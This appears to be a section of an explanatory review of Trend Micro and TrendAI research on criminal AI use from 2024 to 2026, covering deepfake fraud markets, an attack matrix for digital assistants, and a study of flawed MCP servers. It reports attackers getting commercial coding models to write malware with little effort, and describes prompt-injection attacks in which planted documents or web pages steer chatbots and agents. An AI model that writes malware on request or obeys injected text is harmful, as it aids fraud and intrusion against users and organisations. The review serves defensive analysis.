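In August, Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analysed logs that the research group Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' computers. The logs recorded what the attackers had typed into commercial AI tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Some used the tools to write malware, others to expand criminal campaigns or look for software vulnerabilities.

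Safeguards did little to stop them. Most got the models to comply without sophisticated techniques, and one who was refused switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. This contradicts the Xanthorox article's claim that ordinary commercial chatbots refuse any attempt to generate malicious code. It also makes paid jailbreaks look less valuable, although customers may still want the anonymity.

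Results depended heavily on skill. Beginners could produce working malware but had trouble improving it, while experts built sophisticated programs. The 2023 claim about a lower bar was therefore right about getting started, but less so about what beginners could achieve. The logs covered only attackers who had used cloud services and left traces, so they cannot be used to estimate how common any of this was.

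On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The clearest evidence of wider adoption came three weeks later, when the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the NCSC warned about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents find and exploit weaknesses. Their makers originally designed them for authorised security tests. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to these frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold API access. It also said that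 none of the weaknesses were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

If "disruptive" refers to the speed and scale of attacks, the change began about 28 months after the forecast, slightly later than the range Ciancaglini and Sancho gave. If it means new kinds of attack, the NCSC's account suggests that these were still not widespread in November 2026. Either way, both researchers were right to tell defenders in 2024 that they might have more time than they thought.

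Trend Micro's next forecast has held up less well. In its January 2026 update, the company wrote that criminal AI "won't explode in 2026", and Sancho called the outlook "not apocalyptic" but "incremental", according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. By August, Cisco Talos was describing attackers' use of AI as "exploding".

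## Deepfakes, AI assistants and agent software, 2024 to 2026

Ciancaglini and Sancho also followed the market for deepfakes while they were tracking criminal chatbots. In 2020 they knew of few crimes that involved deepfakes. TrendAI reported in *Back to the Hype* that by May 2024 sellers were publishing portfolios and price lists on Telegram. Prices usually ran from $10 for an image to $500 for a minute of video, though some sellers charged more. Most samples showed celebrities so that buyers could judge the quality.

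Other sellers offered to defeat KYC checks, which often require a photo of the new customer holding an identity document. The seller took a stolen document and made a picture of someone holding it. In one sample, that person did not exist. Some sellers guaranteed success with particular exchanges.

The 2020 report had forecast such fraud on a large scale. By 2024 people were clearly selling images for it, but a seller's guarantee is not evidence that the images worked, and the researchers had no figure for accounts opened this way. The offers they described were for still images, which would not get past a bank that checks customers by live video.

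### Cloned voices and faked video

Ciancaglini and Sancho thought the choice between voice and video depended on how well the victim knew the person in the fake. Video was good enough for frauds aimed at the general public, such as false advertisements featuring Elon Musk, but it could not yet fool someone close to the subject. Criminals therefore preferred voice for targeted frauds such as virtual kidnapping, in which the caller pretends to be holding a relative for ransom. A cloned voice was cheaper and more convincing than a video, and it needed only a few seconds of recorded speech, which many people have already posted on social media.

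A case that came to light in February 2024 had already shown that this was too simple. According to CIO Influence, a finance employee approved a $25 million transfer during a video call with apparent company executives. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee may not have known the executives well, so the case does not show that deepfake video could fool a relative, but a fraudster who wants a company's money only has to fool a colleague.

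Poor quality has since become less of a reason for criminals to avoid video deepfakes, though voice probably still costs less. In *Identity has become malleable for cyber attackers*, Sancho still calls voice phishing "extremely mature" and almost free to set up, but says that affordable tools now produce convincing deepfakes of specific people. Trend Micro's *AI犯罪の実態と将来の見通し*, a Japanese-language review of criminal AI in 2025, described deepfakes as widespread in attacks on individuals and companies and in financial fraud. None of these sources compares how often voice and video attacks succeed.

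Most of the worry about deepfakes in elections concerns governments that want to damage a politician's reputation. In *Generative AI in Elections* (October 2024), Sancho and Ciancaglini pointed out that ordinary criminals could also use elections for scams. In July 2025, they and Salvatore Gariuolo published a longer report, *Deepfake It 'til You Make It*. According to Ciancaglini's TrendAI author page, it covers the toolkits criminals use, the underground market, and the ways deepfakes support criminal business.

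### Digital assistants as a route to the victim

From 2024, Ciancaglini wrote increasingly about weaknesses in AI products, a shift from what the 2020 report called malicious "uses" of AI to what it called malicious "abuses".

*The Future of Social Engineering* (2024), by McArdle, Balduzzi and colleagues, credits its ideas to 13 people, including Ciancaglini. It divides any scam into a medium that reaches the victim, a lie, and a request for something such as money or a password. A chatbot could become the medium. For example, a fraudster who has broken into a company's network could plant false information in the documents its internal chatbot reads, then send an employee an instruction to wire money. If the employee checked with the chatbot, it would confirm the instruction.

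This can also work on public chatbots that search the web, because they can pick up false information from any page they find. The team had thought it would work only on private chatbots whose data an attacker could change, and not on ChatGPT or Claude.

*AI Assistants in the Future*, a December 2024 TrendAI paper that Ciancaglini wrote with Gariuolo, Stephen Hilt, Robert McArdle and Rainer Vosseler, included that kind of attack. It covered digital assistants, which are programs that understand ordinary language and can act for the user across several systems. The authors built a matrix of ten scales as a repeatable way to compare assistants and work out which attacks each one would face. The scales cover what the assistant can do for its user, how the two interact, and what the assistant can work out, remember and connect to.

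The scale for agency, for instance, has five levels. At level 0, the assistant only provides information. At level 1, it carries out a single command, such as setting an alarm, and at level 2, it carries out a series of actions from one request. At level 3, it suggests actions towards a goal and waits for approval, and at level 4, it decides and acts without supervision. Another scale measures how much the user trusts the assistant, from just listening to its answers to letting it make decisions with legal consequences.

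The authors then estimated the levels at which each of nine kinds of attack becomes possible. The nine include:

- A malicious add-on has a name that sounds like a real one, such as "Howtel" for "Hotel", and the assistant opens it by mistake.
- An attacker gets the assistant to pass on a false message, for example that Amazon has asked for the user's permission. People may believe it because they trust both the assistant and the brand.
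- A web page closely matches the meaning of what the assistant is searching for, but leads the user somewhere harmful.
- A compromised assistant mentions a real past purchase, says there is a problem with it and asks for financial details.

The last attack suits an assistant that can do some things for its user but cannot make payments by itself. Letting the assistant make payments would make tricking the user unnecessary but allow a worse attack, because an attacker who controlled the assistant could spend the user's money directly.

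Assistants are attractive targets partly because of what they store, which may include passwords, health records, travel plans and a map of the user's relationships. Sancho and Ciancaglini had already examined the risks of data theft in *Your Stolen Data for Sale* (November 2023). The assistant analysis recommended strong authentication, encryption and monitoring for unusual behaviour. It also warned about prompt injection, in which text that an AI system reads contains instructions to the system. When several agents work on a plan, one piece of false information can affect every later step, and people may not notice until much later.

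The matrix was a forecasting tool, and the authors did not attack any real assistant with it. They scored Google's Astra from its release video. To show what a very high score looks like, they also scored E.D.I.T.H., an assistant from the Marvel films that controls a fleet of armed drones.

### Three products from CES 2025

Two months later, in *CES 2025*, Ciancaglini, Gariuolo and colleagues (2025) applied the matrix to three products from that year's consumer electronics show in Las Vegas, using only public descriptions.

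| Product | Purpose | Agency | Knowledge of the user | Links to other services | Attacks that apply, out of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | Wearable device that listens continuously and produces summaries and reminders | 0 or 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Panasonic Umi | Advice on fitness, sleep and nutrition | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Delta Concierge | Travel help in the airline's app | 0 or 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |

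The specific warnings were more useful than the scores. The authors thought a thief was most likely to reach Bee's summaries of private conversations by stealing the owner's login. Someone with data stolen from Umi could pose as a healthcare provider and quote the victim's own health records. False availability results could mislead future travel assistants that make whole bookings.

The lists of attacks are less convincing. Umi and Delta Concierge had the same scores on eight of the ten scales and differed only in the form of their input and output, but only Delta's list includes malicious advertising through an assistant. In December, the authors had written that this attack works by corrupting what the assistant has learned from the user's social network. According to their scores, none of the three products kept that kind of knowledge, and it is hard to see why a spoken question would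 make the attack possible when a typed one would not. The matrix is a good checklist for designers, but its results are not reliable enough to rank products by risk.

### From assistants to agents

The assistant analysis treated each product as a single system, because that is how a user sees it, even if several AI agents work behind the scenes. Ciancaglini's next articles were about the inner workings of such systems. In June 2025 he and Gariuolo published the first part of *The Road to Agentic AI*, a framework for describing agentic systems, their main characteristics and what they mean for security. The second part followed in July, with Fernando Tucci and Balduzzi among the co-authors. It divided the architecture of these systems into layers and discussed the threats to each and ways to secure it.

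In a February 2026 article, Gariuolo, Ciancaglini and Tucci examined OpenClaw, an assistant previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. They described it as powerful, highly autonomous and surprisingly easy to use. A year earlier, the products from CES had scored no more than 1 for agency. TrendAI summarises the article as covering risks inherent to agentic AI. If so, fixing OpenClaw alone would not remove them.

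### The study of MCP servers

An agent can act only through the tools it is connected to. Many connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that gives agents access to one or more tools, such as a database, a folder of files or a command line. Public directories offer thousands of these servers, and developers often download them without knowing who wrote them.

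In June 2026 Ciancaglini, Balduzzi, Alfredo Oliveira and David Fiser published TrendAI's *Stars Don’t Save You*, a study of whether the usual signs of quality help developers choose a safe open-source server. They already had results from an earlier project, *Hunt Them All*, which used AI to search such servers for security problems. Between November 2025 and March 2026 they collected details of 9,695 different servers from GitHub and three specialist directories, Glama, Lobehub and PulseMCP.

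The search flagged 5,832 of them, or 60%. For 3,573, the only problem was that the server did not check who was using it. The researchers did not consider this alarming by itself and removed those servers, leaving 2,259, or 23% of the total. This was a sensible choice, since a server that runs only on its user's own computer may not need a login. The remaining servers had 4,982 issues:

| Issue | What it means | Number |
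|---|---|---|
| No authentication | The server does not check who is using it | 2,054 |
| Arbitrary file access | An attacker can reach files the tool should not touch | 880 |
| Denial of service | An attacker can crash or overload the server | 490 |
| Command injection | An attacker's input runs as a system command | 476 |
| Server-side request forgery | An attacker makes the server contact an address of their choice | 422 |
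| SQL injection | An attacker's input changes a database query | 211 |
| Prompt injection | Text from the server can change what the agent does | 185 |
| Cross-site scripting | An attacker's code runs in a user's browser | 155 |
| Code injection | The server is designed to run code it receives as input | 101 |
| Authorization bypass | A user gets around limits on what they may do | 8 |

The total still includes 2,054 findings of missing authentication on servers that also had another problem, or 41% of all issues counted. Without them, there are 2,928 issues, or about 1.3 per affected server instead of 2.2. The authors had a reason to keep them, because a flaw is easier to exploit when anyone can reach it. If each of these findings is for a different server, 91% of the affected servers lacked authentication, compared with 48% of the others. That would support the authors' view that these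 problems come from generally poor security practice rather than isolated mistakes.

They then compared the average number of issues per server by popularity, measured in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like. The averages were similar for servers with 50 or more stars, 10 to 49, 1 to 9, and none. They were also similar for servers with many or few commits, which are recorded changes to the code, but servers with no commits had the highest average. The researchers explained that these are mostly copies of other projects and inherit their flaws. Servers that a directory had marked as verified did almost as badly as unverified ones. Some directories inspect the code before giving this mark, while others check only who owns the server or how popular it is.

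The first weakness of these comparisons is the detection method. The researchers checked a random selection of the AI's findings by hand, but presented the results without saying how many they had checked or what share were wrong. False alarms could distort the comparison between groups if they are more common in, say, large projects.

It is also unclear which servers the averages cover. TrendAI describes the popularity comparison as one of servers "affected by security issues", which suggests that it leaves out servers with none. Suppose that 10% of popular servers and 30% of unpopular ones have flaws, and that each flawed server has two. The average for flawed servers would be two in both groups, although an unpopular server would be three times as likely to be flawed. Stars would then be useful for choosing a server, but the comparison would not show it.

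Even if the averages cover every server, the authors reported no statistical test for their conclusion that the differences were not significant. They also did not adjust for project size. As they noted, larger projects have more code where something can go wrong, so a popular server with the same number of flaws as a small one may be more carefully written.

Some of the counts are also slightly inconsistent. The chart of common combinations covers 2,173 servers with problems beyond missing authentication, 86 fewer than the main figure, and the authors did not explain the difference. Two of the developers they discussed averaged more than ten issues per affected server. There are only ten types of issue, so these counts must include repeated findings of the same type, and the main table may too.

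The study therefore does not prove that popularity, activity and verification tell a developer nothing. It does show that none of them is a guarantee, and for this a few examples are enough. The authors left out the developers' names:

- One developer had published more than 40 servers for cryptocurrency trading, 13 of which had a total of 101 issues. One server fetched trading news, and a malicious news item could have taken control of it.
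- Another developer made office and computer-control tools, some with up to 1,000 stars. One server with more than 100 stars passed its input straight to a Python function that runs whatever code it receives.
- A commercial vendor sold connections to companies' financial, personnel and identity systems. Seven of its servers had 77 issues. On some, a carefully worded question to an AI agent could have changed the database query behind it. The vendor also allowed queries without a login to Active Directory, which many companies use to manage staff accounts and permissions.

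A flaw in a popular server can also do more damage because more people have installed it. The authors advised developers to review outside code before using it, require authentication, give each server only the access it needs, and check its inputs. They also recommended watching traffic between agents and servers for odd behaviour, such as a weather tool trying to open a file of user accounts.

The article ends by promoting TrendAI's products for monitoring this traffic. The company benefits if developers conclude that they cannot rely on free signals such as stars and badges, which is a reason to want the missing error rates and tests. The advice on code review and access is sound regardless. The authors did not test whether TrendAI's products would have stopped attacks on the servers they found.

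### Criminals' own agents

In November 2026 Ciancaglini returned to criminals' use of AI with *Seven Principles Behind the Adoption of AI in Cybercrime*, written with Sancho and Gariuolo and published two and a half years after the three rules of *Back to the Hype*. They argued that AI was making existing kinds of cybercrime faster, cheaper and easier to expand but had not yet created new ones. According to a Chinese-language summary from TrendAI, attackers had by then used AI agents in real break-ins. How much the agents could do alone still depended on their reliability, access to infrastructure and human supervision.
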